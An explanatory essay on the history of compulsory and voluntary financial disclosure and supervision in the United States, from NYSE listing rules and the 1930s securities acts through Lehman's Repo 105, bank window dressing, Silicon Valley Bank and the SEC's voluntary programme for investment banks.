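The early pressure came from the New York Stock Exchange. In 1866 it asked the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad for its accounts, and the company replied that it made no reports and published no statements. From about 1900 the exchange made newly listed companies agree to publish annual accounts. But until 1910 it also ran an "unlisted department", where shares traded without that agreement. Its main sanction was to stop trading in a company's shares, which would have cost its own members commissions.

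Most large companies were publishing a good deal of financial information by the 1920s. The economist George Benston, who thought the later laws unnecessary, counted what companies on the exchange had disclosed before federal law required it. Practically all of them published a balance sheet and a profit figure, but fewer published other items.

| Companies on the New York Stock Exchange | 1926 | 1934 |
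|---|---|---|
| Published sales | 55% | 62% |
| Published cost of goods sold | 45% | 54% |
| Published depreciation | 71% | 93% |
| Had accounts audited by a certified accountant | 82% | 94% |

The audit figures are impressive for a largely voluntary system, but an audit in 1926 covered only what the company had hired the accountant to examine. Companies also had wide freedom in how they valued assets and calculated profit, so published profits might not be comparable. More than a third of companies still kept their sales secret in 1934, although in theory investors should have forced them to disclose by treating silence as bad news.

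Benston found little evidence of fraud in the financial statements of the period, but there was at least one major exception. Ivar Kreuger's Swedish match and finance group, whose securities many Americans owned, collapsed in 1932, and investigators found that Kreuger had invented a large part of its assets. In January 1933 the exchange announced that companies applying to list from July onward would need independent audits. Federal legislation was already expected by then, so it's hard to credit the change to self-regulation alone.

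### What Congress added

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company selling new securities to the public to file a registration statement, including accounts certified by an independent accountant, and to give buyers a prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 added regular reports from companies whose shares trade on an exchange, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. Under both acts, a company that describes its business honestly can sell shares even if the SEC considers them a poor investment.

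Companies now had to file the same kinds of information in a common form, which made comparison easier. A general duty to tell investors what matters would have left each company to decide what mattered. An investor needs to know whatever is material to a decision to buy, sell or hold, but even an SEC commissioner, Sommer (1973), described answers at that level as having "frustrating generality" in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*.

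Under the 1933 act, buyers can also sue over a material error or omission in a registration statement, and the company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Its directors, underwriters and accountants can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 gives AI developers an easier defence. The 1934 act is more lenient about regular reports, and a company that acted in good faith has a much better defence there.

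The SEC could also investigate a company and demand its records, so investors no longer had to uncover a fraud themselves before anyone acted on it.

Many shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange, and under the 1934 act a company could avoid regular reporting by keeping its shares off the exchanges. In 1964 Congress extended the duties to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 shareholders (750 for the first two years).

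### The dispute over the first two acts

Also in 1964, the Chicago economist George Stigler published the first serious critique of the system. He tracked the prices of large new industrial share issues from 1923–28 and 1949–55 for five years, relative to the market. On this measure, a share that rose 50% while the market doubled counted as having lost a quarter of its value. Stigler concluded that the 1933 act had "no important effect" on the quality of new securities.

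Later corrections undermined the result. According to the legal scholar Seligman, who defends the mandate, the original calculations contained many errors. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later issues had done better than the earlier ones in each of the five years. Stigler's own recalculation showed the same in four of the five years, though some of the differences weren't statistically significant. Stigler had also ignored dividends and hadn't checked that the two groups of shares were equally sensitive to the market. Even with correct calculations, it would have been difficult to separate the act's effects from those of other changes between the 1920s and the 1950s, including a depression and a world war.

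Both sides accepted that the prices of new issues varied less after the act. Stigler thought the SEC had kept risky companies out of the market. Friend and Herman thought that buyers had better information at the start and so had fewer surprises, and that investors who understood the risks were less willing to buy risky issues. In both explanations, the law reduced the number of risky issues. But some of the risk moved to private sales, which the registration rules don't cover. Later researchers found that companies, especially riskier ones, increasingly sold their bonds privately to a few large investors.

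Benston's 1973 study tested the 1934 act by comparing companies that had already published their sales with companies that had not. If investors had been missing something important, the act should have changed the second group's share prices more. Benston found no measurable effect.

The main weakness of Benston's comparison is that the act applied to both groups. Companies that had always published their sales now also faced a public enforcer and penalties for false figures, so any benefit that both groups shared would not show up in the comparison. The companies that had kept their sales secret had also already been publishing their profits. Benston's result is therefore decent evidence that forcing companies to publish their sales too did little for investors, but much weaker evidence about the act as a whole.

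Daines and Jones (2012) compared shares on exchanges with over-the-counter shares that the 1930s acts didn't cover. Exchange shares became easier to trade, particularly on New York's smaller Curb Exchange. But the improvement was often larger for companies that had already disclosed than for those the law compelled to start. The law may have made existing disclosures more believable, or something else may have caused the improvement.

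A newer study supports the first explanation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (2020) examines how informative company earnings were to investors, rather than whether shares rose, and concludes that they became more informative after the 1934 act. This is closer to what a disclosure law is meant to do, because better information can lower the price of an overvalued share as easily as it can raise the price of a good one. The study attributes the change to both compulsory disclosure and stronger enforcement. Because the two arrived together, it can't easily show what a disclosure duty would have done without an enforcer.

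### What happened off the exchanges

The 1964 extension offers a better test because companies on the exchanges had been under the rules for 30 years and could serve as a comparison group. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) matched over-the-counter companies to exchange companies of similar size and similar book value relative to share price. From when the law was first proposed to when it took effect, the most affected companies' shares outperformed the comparison group by 11.5% to 22.1%. Those shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. The companies' operating performance also improved.

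These are large gains, but the biggest figures cover more than a year, and it's difficult to estimate how a share would otherwise have performed over that long a period. Some of the gain may also have been a transfer from company insiders, who could no longer exploit outside shareholders so easily. That would benefit the shareholders without making the economy richer.

Battalio and colleagues (2011) raised a different doubt, pointing out that the dealers' own association already required most over-the-counter companies to send shareholders certified accounts every year. They examined how share prices changed when such companies announced a move to the New York exchange. If compulsory disclosure had been valuable, the move should have brought a smaller gain after 1964, when the companies were already under the rules. They found no significant difference. The SEC may have enforced its requirements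 more strictly than the association did, but the 1964 law probably added less new information than it appears to have done.

The clearest evidence of cost comes from the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for quoting the shares of small companies. A rule phased in from 1999 required these companies to file current financial reports or be removed from the board. Removed companies could still be quoted elsewhere, such as on the less regulated Pink Sheets, according to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004).

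*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) reports that 76% of the companies that hadn't been filing, more than 2,600, chose to leave. Knowledge at Wharton reported 74%, from an earlier draft of the paper. Of the 5,613 companies on the board when the rule began, including those that already filed, 34% were still there in June 2001.

The rule raised the share prices of companies that were already filing and made their shares permanently easier to trade, probably because investors trusted the board more once the companies that didn't file had left. A company deciding for itself whether to disclose would ignore this benefit to others, which is one of the better arguments for a mandate. Shares in companies that began filing because of the rule also became easier to trade, but their prices fell around the announcements of the rule, so investors seem to have expected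 filing to cost more than it was worth.

The estimate of the benefit to existing filers depends on comparing them with small companies on NASDAQ, which may have differed in other ways. The departures are also hard to interpret, because managers may have left either because they couldn't afford an accountant or because they had something to hide. The authorities had introduced the rule partly because of fraud.

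A 2020 SEC rule produced a similar exodus. It required small over-the-counter companies to publish current information by September 2021 or lose their public quotes. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg followed more than 3,000 securities that had no current disclosures. Only about 800 companies began disclosing. Their shares outperformed the market by 19.5% within three days of the first sign that they would comply. Among the others, the proportion with both a buying and a selling price on offer fell from roughly 90% to under 15%.

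Companies with no revenue gained too, which suggests that investors were rewarding something other than good news in the accounts. Part of the gain must have come from keeping the public quote, since by then a company that didn't comply stood to lose it, which was much worse than just staying silent. These gains don't contradict the 1999 prices, because Bushee and Leuz measured how investors reacted to news of the rule, while Bartlett and Honigsberg measured their relief when a particular company decided to comply.

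In both cases, about three-quarters of the previously silent companies stayed silent when the law gave them a way to do so.

### Who checks the auditors

At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued that independent accountants should audit every company selling shares. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the accountants.

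Congress made the audits compulsory but left auditors to supervise themselves for most of the next 70 years. Their professional institute wrote the auditing standards, and from the late 1970s the large firms reviewed one another's work. In one of the last reviews, Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls. Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after its client Enron had gone bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by disagreeing with Enron.

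After a second huge fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's members, and companies fund it through a compulsory levy. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can also set auditing standards and fine firms.

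The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. It also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors. The company still pays its auditor, but its managers no longer choose the firm or negotiate with it on their own.

In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms was 20%. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An opinion can also be correct even if the auditor lacked enough evidence for it. Still, investors would have had little reason to suspect most of these audits, because the great majority of audit reports give a clean opinion.

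The board keeps some of its findings secret. It doesn't name the companies whose audits it criticises, and it publishes its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but a company choosing an auditor can't see the problems that a firm fixed in time.

Audit firms could also cheat on the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, some of them from former board employees whom KPMG had hired. Staff then went back over some of those audits and improved the paperwork. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this and partly for cheating on internal training exams. A good inspection result is evidence of the quality of a firm's ordinary work only if the firm doesn't know in advance which work the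 inspectors will read.

The act was expensive, especially for small companies. In a 2003 survey reported by Knowledge at Wharton, 58% of executives at companies with revenue below $1 billion called compliance costly, compared with 38% at larger ones. The act's most controversial rule required auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls. Regulators repeatedly delayed the rule for smaller companies, and Congress eventually exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares.

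### Lehman's quarter-end accounts

By 2007 the investment bank Lehman Brothers was subject to all these rules. It filed reports every quarter, its executives certified them, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, was under public inspection. Lehman still made its debts look about $50 billion smaller than they were. Valukas (2010) explains how in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, drawing on internal documents and interviews collected for the bankruptcy court.

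Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or "repos". A bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Because this is really a loan, the bank normally keeps the bonds on its balance sheet and records the duty to repay as a debt. In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, and used this unusually large margin to justify recording the transaction as a sale. No American law firm would provide the legal opinion needed for this, so Lehman relied on one from a London firm, under English law, and moved its American bonds to its London subsidiary to carry out the transactions there.

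Suppose a bank has $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of shareholders' capital. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 16. The higher this ratio, the smaller the loss that would wipe the bank out. Just before the quarter ends, the bank "sells" about $50 billion of bonds through Repo 105 and uses the cash to repay other debts. It now reports $350 billion of assets and a ratio of 14. A week or so later it borrows $50 billion again to take back the bonds, and its ratio returns to 16.

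Lehman's actual figures were similar. The ratios here are for net leverage, which excludes certain low-risk assets.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its working papers, Ernst & Young treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as normally important enough to justify correcting the accounts. Repo 105 moved net leverage by 17 to 19 times that amount.

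This was window dressing, a temporary change that makes figures look better on the day they are reported, and a senior member of Lehman's finance group called it that. Investors had been pressing banks to reduce their leverage since mid-2007. Lehman could have sold property loans and other assets that few people wanted, but the low prices would have revealed how overvalued the rest were. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same bonds, which Lehman could usually have arranged instead. As one quarter ended, a manager short of his target asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

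Many people inside Lehman knew about the practice. Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, warned two successive chief financial officers that it could damage the company's reputation if it became public. Bart McDade, who became president in June 2008, had called it "another drug we r on" in an email that April. The Economist (2010) reported that the chief executive, Richard Fuld, said he hadn't known about the transactions. Valukas found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Fuld had been at least grossly negligent over the misleading reports.

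The board of directors, the credit-rating agencies and government regulators were supposed to oversee Lehman, but according to Valukas they did not know about the programme. All of them said they would have wanted the information. Even the outside lawyers who advised Lehman on its disclosures were unaware of it.

The auditor, Ernst & Young, is the exception. It knew about the programme and was comfortable with Lehman's accounting policy. Valukas concluded that there was a plausible case against the firm for professional negligence, partly because it hadn't told the board's audit committee about the transactions or about an employee's allegations. Ernst & Young replied that Lehman's 2007 accounts were fairly presented under American accounting principles, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*. It later paid $99 million to settle with investors and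 $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general.

Valukas didn't decide whether the transactions had technically met the accounting standard, because Lehman's reports could mislead either way. Lehman told readers that it treated repos as loans, but didn't disclose that it had to buy back tens of billions of dollars of bonds. An auditor who checks only whether each entry follows the rules could miss that omission.

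Quarter-end reporting let Lehman reduce its reported assets cheaply. If Lehman had been required to report its average assets over a 91-day quarter, a $50 billion transaction lasting ten days would have reduced the figure by only about $5.5 billion. To reduce the average by the full $50 billion, Lehman would have had to find willing counterparties and pay the extra cost every day of the quarter.

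## How banks came to report to supervisors

American banks were borrowing assets to pass inspections long before Lehman used Repo 105. In 1837, Michigan made it easy for investors to open a bank, and sent state examiners to check that each bank held enough gold and silver to back its paper notes. *The Banker's Thumb*, a draft history by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes how examiners travelling between remote banks one winter kept finding fresh tracks from a heavy sled ahead of them. The sled was carrying the same silver from bank to bank, so each vault looked full when the examiners arrived.

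### Fillmore's proposal

New York began regular bank examinations in 1829. Three commissioners read the banks' books and interviewed their officers, but could only give advice. In 1843, after two financial panics, legislators abolished the commissioners' positions. From then on, the state's comptroller could examine a bank only with credible information that it was unsound or had filed false reports, and had to publish the findings in the newspapers.

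Millard Fillmore, the future president, took over this power in 1848. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) recount that in July Fillmore heard rumours about the Canal Bank of Albany and sent in two examiners, who found more than $300,000 of liabilities and only $1,102 in coin, and closed the bank. Its officers had been lending to themselves and their friends for years, so the examination came much too late. When the Canal Bank's failure put the Pratt Bank of Buffalo under suspicion, Fillmore had that bank examined too, and calmed its customers by publishing a report that it was sound.

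Everyone knew that the comptroller examined only suspect banks, so an examination could ruin a sound one. In January 1849 Fillmore proposed examining every bank once a year, without warning, and letting the comptroller decide whether to publish each report. An examination would then no longer be a bad sign, and the lack of warning would make it harder for a bank to borrow silver for the day of the examination.

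The plan's weakness was that the comptroller could choose whether to publish a report. The article in Financial History (2025) asks whether he would have published only the good reports or only the bad ones. If he had published only the good ones, customers would soon have learned to treat the absence of a report as bad news. The legislature didn't adopt the plan.

Ten years later James Cook, New York's banking superintendent, drew the opposite conclusion from the same weak law. He wanted the state to give up examinations and leave depositors and shareholders to protect themselves. Cook said that bank officers never prepare figures that show their own bank is insolvent, and that the state's power to investigate made people trust those figures more than they should. The one time he used the power, the bank's officers persuaded a court to appoint a receiver, which ended the examination. He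 was right that weak supervision can do harm if people rely on it, but his experience was at least as good an argument for giving examiners more power.

### The bargain in the National Bank Acts

The U.S. Congress created national banks in 1863, partly to help pay for the Civil War, and rewrote the law in 1864. A bank that took a national charter could issue national banknotes, backed by federal bonds that it deposited with the Treasury. The government could also deposit public money with the bank. In return, the bank had to report to a new federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, and admit his examiners. No bank had to apply, and the *National Bank Act* of 1864 let existing state banks convert if the owners of two-thirds of their capital agreed.

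A bank that chose a national charter had to send the Comptroller a sworn balance sheet every quarter and publish it in a local newspaper at its own expense. A late report cost the bank $100 a day. Examiners could question the bank's staff under oath, and the bank paid their fees and travel. An officer who made a false entry to deceive an examiner faced five to ten years in prison. Investment banks later accepted federal supervision voluntarily too, but a national bank could not drop these duties and keep its charter.

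In March 1865, Congress taxed the notes of state banks so heavily that most banks that depended on issuing notes had little alternative to a national charter. A state bank could still fund itself with deposits and avoid federal supervision, so the system was not completely compulsory.

The Comptroller had 15 examiners in 1867, or roughly one for every 100 national banks. According to *The Banker's Thumb*, an examiner asked for a statement of the bank's assets, counted the cash, wrote to other banks to confirm deposits held there, and looked for overdue loans. The report went to Washington and stayed confidential. The Comptroller's office then told the bank by letter what to correct. One examiner, R. W. Derrickson, found loans above the legal limit at 11 of 48 banks.

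The public could read the balance sheets, which the Comptroller also printed in his annual report to Congress. Liberty Street Economics' *Insights from Newly Digitized Banking Data, 1867‑1904* (2023) describes them as surprisingly detailed, with separate figures for loans, cash, government bonds, deposits and banknotes. But the balance sheets didn't show which borrowers had stopped paying, so only the examiner and the Comptroller's staff knew how much of a bank's lending looked likely to be repaid.

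### From fixed dates to surprise dates

The 1864 law set the reporting dates as the first Mondays of January, April, July and October. National banks in large cities generally had to hold reserves equal to 25% of their deposits and notes, so a bank with $1 million of these liabilities needed $250,000. If it normally held only $200,000, it could call in $50,000 of short-term loans to stockbrokers the week before a reporting date, report $250,000 on Monday and lend the money out again on Tuesday.

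Senator John Sherman complained in 1869 that banks were "generally doctored up" for these reports, and that this was visibly disturbing the money supply. Congress responded that year by requiring at least five reports a year, each for a past day chosen by the Comptroller, so a bank could not borrow cash to improve its report after learning the date.

The same law that made the quarterly figures harder to manipulate also abolished the monthly statements of average loans, cash and deposits that national banks had sent in since 1864. Those averages were already fairly hard to manipulate. The extra $50,000 in the example, held for one day, would have raised a 30-day average by less than $1,700.

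Sherman may have exaggerated the effect on the money market. If many banks had called in loans at once, stockbrokers should have had to pay more to borrow. Hoag (2016), in *National bank window dressing and the call loan market, 1865–1872*, tested this with daily New York interest rates on call loans, which lenders could demand back at any time. He used the 1869 change in the law as a natural experiment and found no systematic rise in rates just before the quarterly reporting dates.

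This doesn't prove that banks reported honestly. A bank could borrow cash for a day without calling in loans, or raise cash on too small a scale to move New York's interest rates. An earlier paper, *National bank window dressing, 1866-1871* (Hoag, 2015), compared two sets of figures for Philadelphia banks' cash reserves and found some evidence that the banks had inflated them by about 6%. The two results are compatible if window dressing was real but modest. In the example above, 6% of the bank's usual $200,000 would have been only $12,000.

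For about 45 years, Comptrollers chose surprise dates for bank reports. Around 1914, they began almost always choosing the last business days of June and December, so banks could guess the dates even though the law still allowed surprise. In the 25 years before 1963, 24 of the December reports and 21 of the June reports were for the last business day of the month, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *"Window Dressing" in Bank Reports* (1963).

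### The 1963 hearing

By 1963, about half of the 200 largest banks were window dressing, mostly to climb a trade newspaper's list of the largest banks. Suppose a bank has $900 million of deposits and its local rival has $950 million. The first bank agrees with two banks in distant cities that each of the three will deposit $60 million with the next, in a circle. All three then report an extra $60 million of deposits, which puts the first bank ahead of its rival at $960 million. They cancel the deposits the next day.

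No customer had put in any money, but the reports were true because the deposits existed on the reporting date, so the law against false entries didn't apply. J. L. Robertson, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the House Committee on Government Operations that he knew of no sure way to regulate the practice.

Robertson also pointed out that banks published two kinds of report. They had much more freedom in their voluntary statements, which were the ones most people saw.

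| | Official report | Voluntary statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the date? | The supervisors | The bank |
| Where did it appear? | Often a small notice in a local newspaper | Often a large advertisement in a widely read one |
| Deposits that two banks held with each other | Cancelled out | Could count in full |
| Foreign branches | Excluded | Could be included |
| Money set aside for bad loans | Excluded from totals at most banks | Could be included |

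In December 1962, supervisors accidentally created a good test of voluntary disclosure by asking for official reports as of Friday 28 December. Most large banks also published voluntary statements for Monday 31 December, one business day later. The 100 largest banks' reported deposits rose from $121 billion to almost $129 billion between those dates. Nine of them reported increases of more than 10%, including one of 34%.

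Some of the increase was probably genuine, since businesses move a lot of cash at the end of a year. Different counting rules may explain another part. Deposits at all Federal Reserve member banks, as reported to the Fed, rose by only $5.7 billion over the same days, less than the increase the top 100 advertised. Still, Robertson thought most of the top 100's increase was window dressing.

James Saxon, the Comptroller, wanted to bring back surprise reporting dates. Robertson thought surprise alone wouldn't work, because a bank that had to report honestly for 18 December could still inflate the 31 December statement its customers would read. Reports on different dates each year would also be harder to compare, since deposits change a lot with the season and even within a week. Saxon replied that window dressing already made the figures less reliable. Robertson added that a bank inflating its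 official year-end deposits at least paid a higher deposit-insurance premium, which it would avoid if the official date moved.

Robertson preferred persuasion as a remedy. In the mid-1950s, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had called in the Texas bankers who were window dressing and asked them to stop, and they did. Many bankers elsewhere said they would stop if their competitors did. The Dallas case is decent evidence that voluntary agreement can work when there are few competitors and one official can talk to all of them. Voluntary agreement had not worked nationally, because three federal agencies supervised different banks and none wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage.

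The committee chairman, Dante Fascell, doubted that bankers would police themselves. In its report, the committee recommended persuasion, but also asked supervisors to make banks certify that every report, official or voluntary, contained no window dressing. A banker could then be prosecuted for a false certificate even if the inflated report was literally true. Supervisors would also publish the names of offenders.

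Examiners said they could detect the practice by reading a bank's books, but they rarely looked. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had about 800 examiners for 7,300 banks. Asked by a congressman, Robertson said the Federal Reserve was doing nothing to detect it.

The problem continued after the hearing. Allen and Saunders found in 1992 that large American banks' assets on reporting dates between 1978 and 1986 were still about 2% to 3% above their recent averages. Banks now report for the last day of every quarter and include quarterly averages for some items. The Comptroller can still ask for extra reports on other dates, according to Counsel Stack's *Reports to Comptroller of the Currency*.

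### Silicon Valley Bank's secret findings

Robertson worried less about window dressing than Saxon did, partly because supervisors relied on examinations more than on published reports. Today, federal supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market changes. They also give it an overall rating and a list of problems to fix. The bank's directors see all this but may not reveal it, whereas New York's old rule required an examiner's findings to appear in the newspapers.

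Silicon Valley Bank in California failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The number became public in April, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. Examiners had issued six findings about the bank's liquidity management in November 2021, but they kept its overall rating at a satisfactory 2 until August 2022, when they cut it to 3. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, which still wasn't in place when the bank collapsed.

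Customers knew none of this, although they could have learned much from the bank's accounts. At the end of 2022, the accounts showed a loss of about $15 billion on bonds that the bank planned to keep until they matured. The bank hadn't deducted this loss from its capital, which was about $16 billion. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Most depositors stayed until the bank announced on 8 March that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day.

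The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing a bad rating could itself make a bank fail. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one can't repay everyone at once. If supervisors had announced the downgrade in August 2022, depositors might have run before the bank had time to fix anything. Bankers may also be more open with examiners if what they admit won't appear in the news.

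But secrecy also protected the supervisors from outside questions about why the bank had so many open findings and why the enforcement agreement was taking so long. Shareholders who knew about the findings might have pushed the managers to fix them, and large depositors might have left gradually instead of all at once. This case doesn't show which effect would have been stronger. Depositors ignored a huge published loss for months, so some would probably have ignored a list of management problems too.

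Examiners' opinions also go out of date. Berger, Davies and Flannery found in 2000 that share and bond prices generally predicted changes in large banks' performance much better than supervisors' ratings did, though the ratings might do better soon after an inspection. A published rating could therefore reassure people about a bank that had got into trouble since it was rated.

Publishing findings after a delay of, say, three years would reduce these risks. By then most of the danger of a run would have passed, and outsiders could check whether supervisors had followed up on their own warnings. Banks would still object that old findings can embarrass them, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than a possible run.

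### What markets learned from the 2009 stress tests

In 2009, during a financial crisis, American regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose if the recession got much worse. On 7 May they published the results for each bank, although they normally kept such information secret. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Within six months, nine of the ten had raised enough without new government money.

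*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) compared each bank's share price with what the wider market's movements would predict. It found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. The test therefore gave investors information about the size of the shortfalls that the banks' own accounts had not provided.

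Publishing bad results was safer than usual because the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Depositors had little reason to run from such a bank. It is therefore hard to say how much of the calm that followed came from the information and how much from the promise. The 2009 experience is also weak evidence for publishing bad findings about a bank that nobody has promised to rescue.

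A published test can also give false comfort. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. The regulators had published their results, but they had tested the banks against too mild a crisis. Publishing detailed data at least lets outsiders try a harsher scenario.

### Whether to publish the test itself

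In 2010 Congress made annual stress tests and public summaries of their results compulsory. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has also used the results to set how much capital each large bank must hold. It published each year's hypothetical recession but only partial descriptions of the models it used to estimate banks' losses. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenario before using it.

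The banks have a reasonable complaint. A mistake in a model could force a bank to hold billions of dollars more than it needs, and the bank can't find the mistake without reading the model. Outside economists with access could also find errors that make the test too easy, which banks have no reason to report.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, voted against the proposal. Opponents fear that banks will look for assets whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the published model predicts a 2% loss on a type of loan that would lose 6% in a bad recession. A bank that moved $50 billion into these loans would show a loss of $1 billion in the test but lose $3 billion in the recession. If several banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the same error.

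Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, provide some evidence for this fear. Their regulator published its stress-test model in detail and had to consult the public before changing it. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator left the model's main assumptions unchanged for years while the mortgage market became riskier. Both companies were still passing the test shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The regulator's failure to update the model did at least as much harm as publishing it, so a regulator that publishes its models also needs to be able to change them quickly. The Federal Reserve's proposal would make that harder by requiring the Fed to invite comments before every important change.

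## Voluntary financial supervision that was tried and replaced

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a compulsory supervisor when they failed in 2008. Wall Street's five largest independent investment banks were under compulsory supervision for only part of their business, and had volunteered to let the SEC supervise the rest. By the end of that September, none of the five remained an independent investment bank, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had declared that "voluntary regulation does not work" and ended the programme.

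### Why the investment banks volunteered

A large investment bank is a group of companies. The SEC had legal power over the group's broker-dealer, the company that buys and sells securities for customers and for itself, but not over its parent or most of its sister companies. Trouble elsewhere in the group could make the broker-dealer fail, for example by frightening its lenders. When Congress rewrote banking law in 1999, it did not give any agency compulsory authority over the parent companies of investment banks, an omission that Cox (2008) called "a costly mistake" in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*.

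In 2004 the SEC offered these groups a bargain called the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which it set out in *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004). A broker-dealer must hold enough "net capital" to pay its customers if it has to close. When calculating net capital under the standard rule, it subtracts fixed percentages from the value of its securities because it might have to sell them quickly. Firms that joined the programme could calculate these deductions with their own mathematical models, and the SEC expected this to reduce the deductions substantially.

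Suppose a firm has $10 billion of capital before deductions. If the deduction is $4 billion under the fixed percentages and $2 billion under the firm's own models, joining raises its net capital from $6 billion to $8 billion, although it owns the same securities.

EU law also gave the firms a reason to join. It required a foreign financial group to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group to an equivalent standard. The firms feared that without such supervision they would face extra capital charges in Europe or have to set up a separate holding company there. ProPublica cites a New York Times report that the banks lobbied heavily for the programme because they preferred the SEC to European regulators.

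In exchange, the parent company sent the SEC a balance sheet and income statement every month, along with estimates of how much each business line could lose and some of the risk reports its senior managers read. It had to let examiners in, keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans.

The public saw none of these reports. The SEC explained that firms might hesitate to join if it couldn't keep their information confidential. It also decided against requiring the extra public disclosures proposed in a draft international banking standard, because the standard wasn't final.

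A firm could leave on 45 days' notice, although the SEC could lengthen that period. The SEC could also revoke a firm's right to use its own models. If a firm's risk controls failed, the SEC could impose conditions, such as limits on the firm's business.

### What SEC staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, joined in November 2005. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. On 16 March it announced its sale to JPMorgan, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By its own figures, it had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. In early March it had $21 billion of liquid assets, more than four times the $5 billion it needed.

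The requirements were partly at fault, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The one-year test assumed a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had developed a more realistic 60-day test by November 2006. The programme also set no limit on leverage, and Bear Stearns' assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital.

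The SEC's staff had noticed many of the dangers. They knew before Bear Stearns joined that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its own internal limits. They knew that its risk managers were short of staff, worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt, and at various times lacked expertise in mortgages. In 2006 they discussed problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary that Albert Kyle, an economist and the inspector general's expert, considered precisely the kind of risk that became the subprime crisis. But they didn't make the firm cut its exposure, and Kyle found no sign that they had required or even informally pressed it to raise new capital before March 2008.

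In early 2006, staff also believed that Bear Stearns was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. Monthly reports should make this easier to spot, because they cover the eight month-ends a year when the firm publishes nothing. Lehman Brothers was also in the programme, yet its regulators did not learn about Repo 105.

The SEC had been careless in other ways. It admitted four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them, and staff let the firms' internal auditors do work that the rule reserved for external ones. A different SEC division was late in reviewing Bear Stearns' annual report. The inspector general thought a prompt review could have given investors useful information about the firm's subprime mortgages and perhaps helped dispel the rumours.

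The audit did not try to determine what caused the collapse. In response to the audit, SEC staff said that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. This is a reasonable defense of the staff's forecasts, but a weaker excuse for ignoring a firm's breaches of its own limits.

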